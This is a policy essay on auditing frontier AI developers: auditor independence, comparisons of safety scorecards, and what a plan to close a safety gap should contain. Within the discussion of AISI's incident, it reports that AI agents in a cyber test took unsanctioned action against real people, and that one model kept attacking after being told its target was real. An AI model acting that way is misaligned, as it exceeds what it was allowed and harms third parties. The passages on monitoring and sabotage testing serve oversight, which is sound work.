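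Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Developers also rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of the underlying evidence, because people need to be able to inspect judgements before they can develop safety standards from them.

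She is right about loss of control, where even experts disagree about what good evidence would look like. On more ordinary matters, auditors can do better. They can check whether a company's monitor covers all its agents, whether it ran the tests it promised, and whether it encrypts its stored weights. The EU Code of Practice already covers many of these matters in detail, and at least four of the six companies have signed its safety chapter. The signatories' auditors could use that chapter now, and the others could adopt it for the audit without accepting the whole Code.

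METR also showed that auditors can be useful before a standard exists, when it found the miscounted survey answer and the unknown vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring. The best use of early audits may be to find out what the standard should contain. That requires auditors to publish enough detail for others to learn from, which can be hard, as Anthropic's redactions in November show.

### Who pays the auditor, and who can dismiss them?

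Brundage and colleagues take their main warning from financial auditing. Auditors failed to stop enormous frauds at firms such as the American energy company Enron and the German payments company Wirecard, and the problem is worse when an auditor gets most of its income from a few large clients. Frontier AI has only about a dozen large potential clients, so an auditing firm that lost one after a harsh report might lose a tenth of its market.

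Their remedies include public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, all developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose each company's auditor. California's SB 813 takes the smaller step of barring fees that depend on the audit's result.

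An unpaid auditor can still depend on the developer it audits. METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 without pay, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication, and METR then signed off on the final text. METR also needs companies to keep giving it access.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that such ties could disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. METR also devised the type of safety policy that Anthropic adopted in 2023, so although Anthropic set its own thresholds, METR is partly reviewing its own approach.

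METR's published reviews are some evidence against the suspicion of leniency, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to call Anthropic's main safety argument far from adequate. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors are there by law, and the bank can't remove them.

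Working inside the company could make the social problem worse. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk go to staff drinks on Fridays and find it difficult to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because even a million documents can be useless. Rotating evaluators regularly would limit the friendships, but each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems.

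Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. This leaves out friendship, shared offices and future job offers. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees company auditors in the US. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They would leave the audits to private organisations, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and because doing so spreads power over AI more widely.

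That division of work seems sensible, provided that the law also gives auditors a right of access. Without that right, the overseer could still punish a lenient auditor, but it couldn't help a strict one whose client had ended the contract.

### Too few auditors for too many models

Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. METR had one person at Anthropic in March. Demand for auditors is about to grow, since Illinois requires annual audits of large developers from January 2027, just after the White House deadline for hiring auditors.

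Brundage and colleagues propose letting a lead auditor subcontract specialists in security, biology or governance, and accrediting auditors in tiers so that new firms could start with easier work. They also want legal protection for good-faith auditors and safety researchers. Charnock and colleagues suggest involving several evaluation organisations where one lacks the expertise. Large consultancies could supply people quickly, but they are much more used to reviewing a company's alert records than to working out whether a model is hiding its abilities. The likeliest recruits for the second kind of work are now at AI companies, so a long cooling-off period would protect independence but worsen the shortage of qualified auditors.

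Developers also release new models faster than auditors can complete thorough audits. METR published its summaries for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks apart, while an AAL-2 audit takes months at least. METR's October review of Anthropic's July models came out after Mythos 5.1 was released, so the reviewers' judgement about limited capabilities applied to models that were no longer the company's newest.

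Auditors can save time by reviewing the parts of a company that change slowly less often. A thorough review of governance and safety culture is perhaps needed only once a year. Filters, permissions and agents' tools can change overnight. For parts like these, Brundage and colleagues propose automated monitoring, with a new review after a major release or a serious incident.

They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. METR's agreement in October, for instance, could have included a condition that it would lapse once an Anthropic model exceeded a set score on tests of covert sabotage. Anthropic would then have had to seek a new review before citing METR's agreement for a more capable model.

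## How do developers score against best practice?

Frontier developers score poorly in the two main recent comparisons. No company scored above a C+ in the latest AI Safety Index or above 34% in a detailed study of safety frameworks. Both rely mostly on public documents, so they are better evidence of what companies promise and disclose than of how safely companies work.

### The AI Safety Index

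The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- *Risk assessment* (6 indicators) covers the tests a company has actually run on its flagship model.
- *Current harms* (9) covers safety test scores, privacy, incidents and military use.
- *Safety frameworks* (4) covers the company's published policy.
- *Existential safety* (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
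- *Governance and accountability* (4) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- *Information sharing* (10) covers openness, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent out a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

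| Company | Overall (score) | Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
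| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Five of the nine companies have published safety frameworks. The reviewers found that these rarely contain numerical thresholds, and that some lack independent audits or clear decision authority. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews safeguards. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers couldn't tell which body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives its board no stated power over releases, and xAI's names no decision-maker.

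No company had run a controlled trial of human uplift on the flagship model that the reviewers graded. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after a period of broad internal use. No other company disclosed when outside testing took place relative to internal use, so others may have done the same or worse.

Since the winter edition, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited xAI with numerical thresholds but criticized its framework for not specifying what would happen if a model crossed one. The reviewers made the same criticism in 2026. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

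Some grades changed for reasons other than developers' conduct. The summer edition added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and one new reviewer joined the panel. xAI received an F for current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. The new incident indicator would have made those reports more prominent.

### Grading the text of safety frameworks

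*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, is narrower but much more detailed. The group graded only the frameworks of twelve companies, not their model reports or research papers. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each of the 65 criteria, and for each score they quoted the relevant text, explained the score and suggested an improvement.

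A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means nothing is missing. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups.

| Group | Examples | Median | Best company | Best of every company combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Searching for unknown risks; modelling how harm happens | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
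| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting the maximum acceptable risk; measurable thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards, monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Risk officers, audit, board oversight | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%).

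Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard that borrows from industries with decades of practice, so low scores were likely. A fairer test is to compare developers with a hypothetical company that combined the best text any company had written for each criterion, which would score 54%. Anthropic's score is about 63% of that hypothetical score, and the median company's is a third of it.

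Three areas were especially weak:

- Nine companies scored 0% on committing to search for risks that nobody has identified yet, and the other three got at most 10%.
- Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. None combined a level of harm with a probability.
- The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

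All twelve also scored 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

Most AI companies could adopt good governance now because they have examples to copy. Banks and airlines already have risk committees and internal auditors, and G42's framework has a management risk committee that scored 90%. Setting an acceptable level of risk is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes in its November update that clear methods for doing this don't yet exist. It is therefore fairer to blame a company for having no risk officer than for failing to estimate the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic.

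### One criterion, two companies

One of the 65 criteria is whether a framework defines, at least in words, the most risk the company will accept in each area. The definition can be a scenario instead of a number. Meta scored 75% on this criterion and Google DeepMind scored 10%.

For each type of risk, Meta's framework lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", such as widespread economic damage to people or companies through large-scale fraud. A grader can therefore point to a named outcome in each area, as the criterion requires.

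Google DeepMind's framework ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but doesn't define "heightened" or "severe". It also states that its misalignment thresholds are only illustrative and have no criteria for acceptable risk. A grader can see that the company has considered the subject but can't find a limit, and a bare acknowledgement scores 10%.

The difference between the scores is fair, but 75% seems generous, and a stricter grader might give Meta 50%. Meta says which outcomes it wants to prevent, but not how likely they would have to be for it to hold a model back. On the next criterion, which requires severity and probability together, Meta got 10%, mostly for saying it hopes to encourage work on measuring risk.

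Small judgements like this can change the ranking. If all 65 criteria counted equally, the 65-point difference on this one would change the overall score by one percentage point, which is Meta's entire lead over Google DeepMind. The actual weights vary, but a lead that small is weak evidence of a real difference between the two companies.

### Scoring against the EU Code and SB 53

For its winter edition, the Future of Life Institute set company frameworks beside the measures in the EU Code of Practice. This is closer to a legal benchmark than SaferAI's criteria are. The comparison shows the frameworks as they stood in late 2025:

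| What the Code calls for | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone to assure the board that risk processes are adequate, with help from auditors | Audits of the security programme | Independent security audits | Auditing only as an example of a safeguard | No audit function | No audit function |
| A board committee or independent body to oversee risk management | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | A board committee; the board can reverse decisions | Named councils, but only in an older version | An unspecified leadership team | None |
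| Channels for staff to raise concerns | Anonymous reporting without retaliation | A policy on raising concerns | None in the framework | None in the framework | Staff can go to government agencies about imminent threats |

Even the two leaders' audits dealt mainly with security, while the Code wants assurance about the whole process for managing severe risks.

A gap in this table isn't proof of a breach. Meta never signed the Code, and the companies have since revised their frameworks.

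In the summer edition, the institute added SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws to its comparison, but only as background for the reviewers. An F therefore doesn't mean that a company broke the law.

Outsiders could fairly easily score developers on part of SB 53 by checking whether each framework covers the ten required topics. They would struggle to check whether a developer follows its framework, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for this.

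### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

An older comparison, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that companies began signing in July 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. A company got a point only if it had published enough evidence.

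OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The average was about 53%.

The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Watermarking and similar ways of tracing AI-generated content had the highest average, 92%, but many companies got full scores because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark.

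These scores are too old to be much of a guide to the companies' current models, and the leading companies have since rewritten their policies. Even at the time, a high score didn't show that the commitments had changed what a company did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices already fitted the commitments better.

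An even earlier comparison had similar results for the leading companies. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, scored companies on 42 policies from the UK government's 2023 list and found that none met more than 82% of them.

### Poor practice or poor disclosure?

A company may get a low score because it does something badly or because it doesn't write about it. Mistral, for example, has published no safety framework, and the index gave it an F in that domain. But Mistral signed the EU Code, which doesn't require companies to publish a full framework. If Mistral has sent one to the AI Office, the reviewers couldn't have graded it.

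Security scores also depend on how much companies disclose. In SaferAI's study, Amazon got the top score for protecting model weights, 74%, partly because its framework has nearly three pages on the subject and names its encryption standards. Naver and xAI scored 0% because their frameworks gave no details. These scores don't show which company's weights would be easiest to steal. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade weight protection, because companies disclose so little about it.

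The graders have different answers to this objection:

- The Future of Life Institute uses its survey to fill gaps, though it still has to assume that what companies say is true.
- Stelling and colleagues argue that their criteria cover things a company ought to publish. A low score therefore means that the framework, taken at its word, probably describes inadequate risk management.
- Wang and colleagues point out that for every question about model weights, at least one company had published enough to pass. Other companies could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

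These are good reasons to want more disclosure, but a disclosure score still doesn't measure safety. Public documents can also make a company look better than it is, as METR found with Anthropic's monitoring.

### Who chooses the weights?

The ranking also depends on what the graders count. xAI comes seventh when the index's six domains are weighted equally, but it would come fifth on safety frameworks alone, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published framework. Letter grades also exaggerate some small differences. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, so its fall from C+ to C may mean very little.

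Some indicators are debatable measures of safety. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. One information-sharing indicator is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A careful developer might disagree with that policy. Reviewers can give such indicators little weight, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether they did or how much they disagreed with one another.

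The other studies are easier to check. Wang's and Stelling's groups published every score with the reasons for it, and the Leverhulme Centre put its scores in an open spreadsheet that readers can change. This openness also helps when a scorer has a conflict of interest. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write the framework it later ranked third, and readers can look up the quotations behind G42's scores.

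Even yes-or-no questions leave room for judgement. In the White House study, two people scored every question separately and agreed 75.6% of the time before discussing their differences. If each had answered at random, saying yes 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half, so their actual agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect.

### Better text without better conduct

A company could raise its score by rewriting its framework without changing its practices. If it copied the best passages from its rivals' frameworks, it would get 54% in SaferAI's study, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not whether the company designed it well or keeps it. For example, xAI's framework promised to share test results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card).

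On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI had the best score. These smaller developers may have better ideas about governance, or they may promise more because they face less pressure to follow through.

A framework's wording can also get weaker between versions. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework replaced the names of its oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". Both companies lost points. Their conduct may not have changed, but outsiders had fewer clear commitments to hold them to.

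Stelling and colleagues argue that only independent audits can show whether a company follows good practice or just describes it well, though they hope that fines under SB 53 will also help. But the fines encourage companies to make vague commitments, which score worse than firm ones. Since a bad score causes a company only some embarrassment, its lawyers will probably prefer vague wording such as "may".

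### Where the comparisons agree

OpenAI scored 83% on its White House promises, 33% on its framework and a C in the index. These results are compatible because the studies set different standards. The White House study gave full marks for only some published evidence on each part of a promise, while SaferAI reserves them for exemplary risk management. Similarly, the six companies whose policies contain all nine of METR's common elements scored between 18% and 34% with SaferAI.

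Anthropic and OpenAI rank in the top two in all three studies, though not always in the same order. SaferAI and the index's reviewers also agree that thresholds are vague, independent oversight is weak and companies are poorly prepared for loss of control. Their findings are less independent than they seem, because the index uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and some of SaferAI's evidence. But the index's experts gave their own grades, and anyone can read a framework and see that it contains no numerical limit on risk.

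The scorecards disagree most clearly about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead, while the index gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they credited Meta for more explicit commitments, while the other two also considered factors such as safety research and model cards. SaferAI's scores are therefore more useful to a regulator that wants to know what it can hold a company to, while the index is a better guide to what the company has done.

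## What must a plan to close a gap contain?

An outsider who reads a good plan to close a gap can tell which requirement the developer does not meet, how and by when it will fix this, and what it must stop doing if it misses the deadline. No AI rule requires all of this. The EU Code of Practice calls for "remediation plans" but doesn't list what belongs in one, so several of the elements below come from older rules on computer security.

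### What existing rules ask for

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework suggests that an organisation write two profiles. The current profile describes how it manages AI risks now, and the target profile describes the outcomes it wants. The organisation can compare them to find the gaps, then write action plans in order of priority and estimate the staff and money it needs. The framework doesn't require these plans to include specific fields. The organisation picks its own target, so a modest target will produce few gaps.

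US federal agencies use a stricter form, the plan of action and milestones, for weaknesses in their computer systems. The White House budget office's 2001 instructions gave it eight columns: the weakness, the office responsible for fixing it, the estimated funding, the scheduled completion date, key milestones with dates, changes to milestones, how the agency found the weakness, and the current status. An agency that falls behind leaves the original date in place and records the change separately, so readers can see how late the fix is.

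The corrective-action clause of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company that fails to meet a requirement to bring the problem under control, deal with the consequences, find the cause, and check whether the same thing has happened or could happen elsewhere. The company must then fix the cause, review whether the fix worked, and keep records. The clause doesn't mention deadlines or named owners. A separate clause on objectives requires the company to set out who will do what, with which resources and by when, so a company that made closing the gap a formal objective would have most of a plan.

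The EU Code requires signatories to assess their own safety frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or their adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. Samwald and colleagues give serious incidents and near misses as examples of such grounds, so the break-in at Hugging Face probably required OpenAI to assess its framework early.

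Half of the assessment covers whether the framework is adequate for the risks over the next 12 months, and the other half covers adherence. The adherence half must list "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence" since the last assessment, and any measures the company needs to take to keep following the framework. If either creates a risk of future non-adherence, the company must make remediation plans.

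The Code doesn't require a plan from a company that broke its framework once and decides it won't happen again. The plans it does require cover only the company's adherence to its own framework. If the framework itself is too weak, the company has to update it without undue delay and explain the change in a changelog, but it doesn't have to write a plan with steps.

The European Commission has a stronger tool in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the official text of its power to request measures from providers of general-purpose models. It can request three kinds:

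- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and legal representatives;
- measures to reduce a risk, if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk";
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

The first kind doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission would therefore probably have to evaluate a model before it could make the developer fix a safety gap. Oddly, the wording doesn't require an evaluation before a recall, only that the recall be "necessary and appropriate".

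Article 93 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify what a provider's commitments to reduce a systemic risk must contain, so the Commission would have to negotiate dates and tests case by case. The AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting any measures. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to European competition law, where the Commission can also make remedies offered by companies binding. A provider that fails to carry out a requested measure can face a fine.

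The table compares what the five rules ask for. "Partly" means that a rule touches on the element without requiring it in a plan.

| Element | NIST AI framework | Federal plan of action | ISO/IEC 42001, corrective action | EU Code, framework assessment | AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement missed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Present practice, with evidence | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
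| Cause | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk while the gap is open | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Interim limits | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner and budget | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dated milestones | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Test that shows closure | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Independent check | No | No | No | No | Partly |
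| Public disclosure | No | No | No | No | No |
| What stops if a date passes | No | No | No | No | No |

All five entries in the table call for a plan to state the problem and the action to fix it. Only the federal plan firmly requires an owner, funding and dates, and only ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU Code call for the cause. No AI rule in the table requires a developer to publish its plan or to stop anything automatically when it misses a date. None of them requires an outsider to confirm that the gap has closed, although a company with an ISO certificate has to satisfy its auditor that it has dealt with serious failures.

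### Describing the gap

A plan should start with the exact requirement, including the document and version it comes from. For example, it should say "The EU Code normally requires outside evaluators to test a model, and nobody outside tested this one" rather than "Our testing needs to improve," which could mean almost anything. Without the version, a developer might measure itself against an older, easier text.

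The plan must next describe the company's current practice, with evidence that someone else could check. If a company claims to monitor 95% of its internal agents, it should say how it counted them. A monitor that covers 950 of 1,000 known agents leaves 50 unmonitored, plus any that the company forgot to count.

A plan must identify the cause of the gap, which is easy to skip but determines whether the fix will last. In October 2024, Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of its scaling policy during the first year. It had finished a round of evaluations three days late and replaced some test tasks specified in the policy. Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy.

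Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. In three cases it rewrote or clarified the policy as part of its remedy, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It also began systematically tracking gaps like the missing techniques.

This may have been sensible, since a rushed evaluation can be worse than a slightly late one. But a developer can close a gap either by improving its conduct or by relaxing the requirement, and readers need to know which it did. Signatories of the EU Code have less freedom to relax their frameworks, because the frameworks must stay state-of-the-art.

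### Limiting the risk in the meantime

The plan should also estimate who could exploit the gap while it is open, what they could do, and how likely this is. The risk grows the longer the gap stays open. If a gap creates a 1% chance of a serious incident each month, the risk is about 2% over two months and about 11% over a year, because the chance of getting through all 12 months safely is 0.99^12, or 89%. Nobody will know the monthly rate precisely, but even a rough range helps a company decide whether a slow, thorough fix is acceptable.

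Interim limits reduce the risk until the permanent fix is ready. A company with a weak misuse filter might offer the model only to customers it has vetted. One that can't contain its agents might cut off their internet access. These limits should start when the company finds the gap. If the company waits for executives to approve the whole plan, it will have no protection during the riskiest period.

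### Making the fix happen

The plan should fix the cause of the gap as well as the gap itself. If staff skipped a test because the release schedule left no time for it, running the test now closes the gap, but they will skip it again at the next release unless the schedule changes.

One person should own the plan and have enough authority over the teams that must do the work. The plan also needs a budget of money, staff and, for AI, computing power. Anthropic admits in its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", so an owner without a budget will tend to lose out to those priorities.

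Milestones make delays visible early. If a plan has only one deadline, in December, a company can be too far behind in June to finish on time without anyone outside the project noticing. The federal practice of keeping the original date visible is worth copying, because otherwise moving a deadline can hide the delay.

The developer should decide how to test whether the gap has closed before the work begins. If it chooses the test afterwards, it will be tempted to pick one that it already passes. The test should measure the result of the work. For example, if ten outside experts each spend 40 hours trying to get around a new filter and none succeeds, that is much better evidence that the gap has closed than the fact that the filter was installed.

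### Checks, disclosure and missed dates

Someone outside the project, and preferably outside the company, should run the closure test or at least watch it. A competition case against Microsoft shows how long a failure can last without such a check. In 2009 Microsoft gave the European Commission a precise, binding commitment to offer Windows users in Europe a choice of web browser. From May 2011 to July 2012, an update to Windows 7 left out the choice screen, and about 15 million users never saw it. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013. The failure lasted 14 months even though anyone installing the software could have noticed it, and a missing safeguard inside an AI company would be far harder to spot.

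Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures. The review does not cover substance, so it could confirm that Anthropic had published a required report without testing the safeguards the report describes.

Security gaps are difficult to disclose because attackers can use a detailed plan to find them. The regulator could receive the full plan while the public learns that a gap exists, which requirement it concerns and when the company expects to close it. Once the gap is closed, the company could publish the details and the test result. The EU Code doesn't require all of this. Signatories must give the AI Office their unredacted framework and any update within five business days, but that rule doesn't mention remediation plans, so the office may have to ask for them.

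Finally, the plan should specify what the developer must stop doing if it misses a deadline. The US Defense Department sets a similar rule for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. A contractor that needs the second level of cybersecurity certification can get it conditionally if it earns at least 80% of the available points, meets all the most important requirements, and has a plan to meet the rest. It then has 180 days to meet them and pass a closing assessment. If it fails, the conditional status expires and it can't win new contracts that require that level. Frontier developers currently face no consequence as automatic as this for failing to close a safety gap.

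### How a UK institute handled its own gap

In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to its *Incident Report*.

The institute's security team contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, and AISI published its report a week later. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and named three changes to make before resuming them:

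- tighter controls on agents' access to the internet;
- monitoring of evaluations in real time;
- a reassessment of how it designs the evaluations and the environments they run in.

By 1 October, AISI had made all three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber agency. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as the first phase of a longer effort. AISI resumed most of its evaluation work and published an account of what it had changed and what remained to be done.

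This is a good model because the interim limit came first and applied only to the activity that had gone wrong, so other work could continue. The pause lasted about nine weeks, but its end depended on meeting conditions instead of reaching a date, so slow progress would have made it longer.

The conditions could have been stricter. "Monitor evaluations in real time" requires an action but not a result, so AISI could meet it with a monitor that catches nothing. A better condition would be that the monitor stops every one of a set number of escapes staged by staff. The announcement that the conditions had been met also came from AISI itself. Support from another government agency helps, but an outside tester would have made the claim more convincing.

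AISI published its study of the models' part in the incident three weeks after resuming. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for the worst attack. In a replay, telling it that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce how often it attacked (AISI, 2026), so a plan that relied on clearer instructions would probably have failed. AISI could reasonably resume before finishing this study because its new controls are meant to prevent harm however a model behaves.

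Pausing was also easier for AISI than it would be for a company, because AISI sells nothing and could not lose customers to a rival. However, governments got less information about new models during the pause.

### Anthropic's safety roadmap

Anthropic publishes something close to a long-term remediation plan. Since February 2026, its scaling policy has required a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. These are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and the company grades its own progress. Its Risk Reports must mention changes to the roadmap and any goals the company missed.

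Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of goals it has completed or changed, shows how this has worked so far.

| Goal | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choose ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Chose two by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; set no follow-up goal |
| Study the cost of extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
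| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Done by 8 July |
| Check alignment with Claude's constitution, the document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly met; retired on 19 October |
| Build a better way to find jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic's jailbreak goal included a good test of whether the gap had closed. In February, Anthropic promised to match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. It then compared its automated system with the best human entries on eight questions for each of three generations of its biological weapons filters, 24 comparisons in all. The system won 23 and tied one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but it had set the test before it knew the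 result.

Anthropic's alignment goal lacked a clear test. The company had promised to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments about alignment, which means attacking them to find flaws, but later reported doing this less extensively than intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That is a fair reason, and Anthropic was open about it. But the company put no number on "thoroughly", so outsiders can't tell whether it nearly met the goal or missed it badly.

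Ten days before the security study was due, Anthropic moved its date because it wanted the same staff to work on broader security improvements. It now aims to complete a "strong majority" of those improvements by 1 July 2027, a target it could meet without completing the hardest ones. The study was about extreme security, yet the team mostly built and tested software environments and did little work on physical security.

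The public roadmap names no owner or budget for any goal, and missing a goal doesn't require Anthropic to stop anything. Anthropic shares an unredacted version with all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, so insiders may know more. The company says it will try not to weaken goals just because it can't achieve them. The roadmap shows progress better than most of what the industry publishes. But it starts from what Anthropic hopes to achieve, not from a requirement it has failed to meet, so it isn't really a remediation plan.

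### A worked plan

Suppose a benchmark requires two people to approve any access to a model's weights, so that no single employee can steal them. Anthropic described plans for a similar control in 2024. A hypothetical developer has the control at six of the ten sites where it stores its strongest model.

The other four sites are two data centres that serve customers (sites 7 and 8), a research cluster (site 9) and a backup store (site 10). At these sites, 120 people can each copy the weights alone: 15 at each data centre, 80 at the research cluster and 10 at the backup store.

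Meeting the requirement at 60% of its sites doesn't give the developer 60% of the protection, because every site holds the same weights and a thief needs to break into only one.

| Element | Entry in the plan, dated 4 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Requirement missed | Two people must approve every access to model weights, at every site |
| Present practice | Sites 1–6 comply and sites 7–10 do not, according to access logs and a login test at each site on 16 December |
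| Cause | A different team opened the four newer sites, and nobody had to check a site before copying weights to it |
| Risk while open | Any of 120 people, or a hacker using one of their accounts, could steal the model |
| Interim limits | By 8 January, delete the weights from sites 9 and 10, and cut access at sites 7 and 8 from 30 people to 6; review each access daily; send no new model to sites 7–10 |
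| Action | Install the approval system at all four sites, and block transfers of weights to any site that hasn't passed the closure test |
| Owner and budget | The head of security; $900,000 and four engineers for ten weeks |
| Milestones | Site 7 by 29 January; site 8 by 12 February; sites 9 and 10 by 12 March |
| Closure test | One person tries five routes at each of the ten sites, including emergency accounts and backup tools; all 50 attempts must fail |
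| Independent check | An outside security firm runs the test by 26 March and searches the network for copies at unlisted sites |
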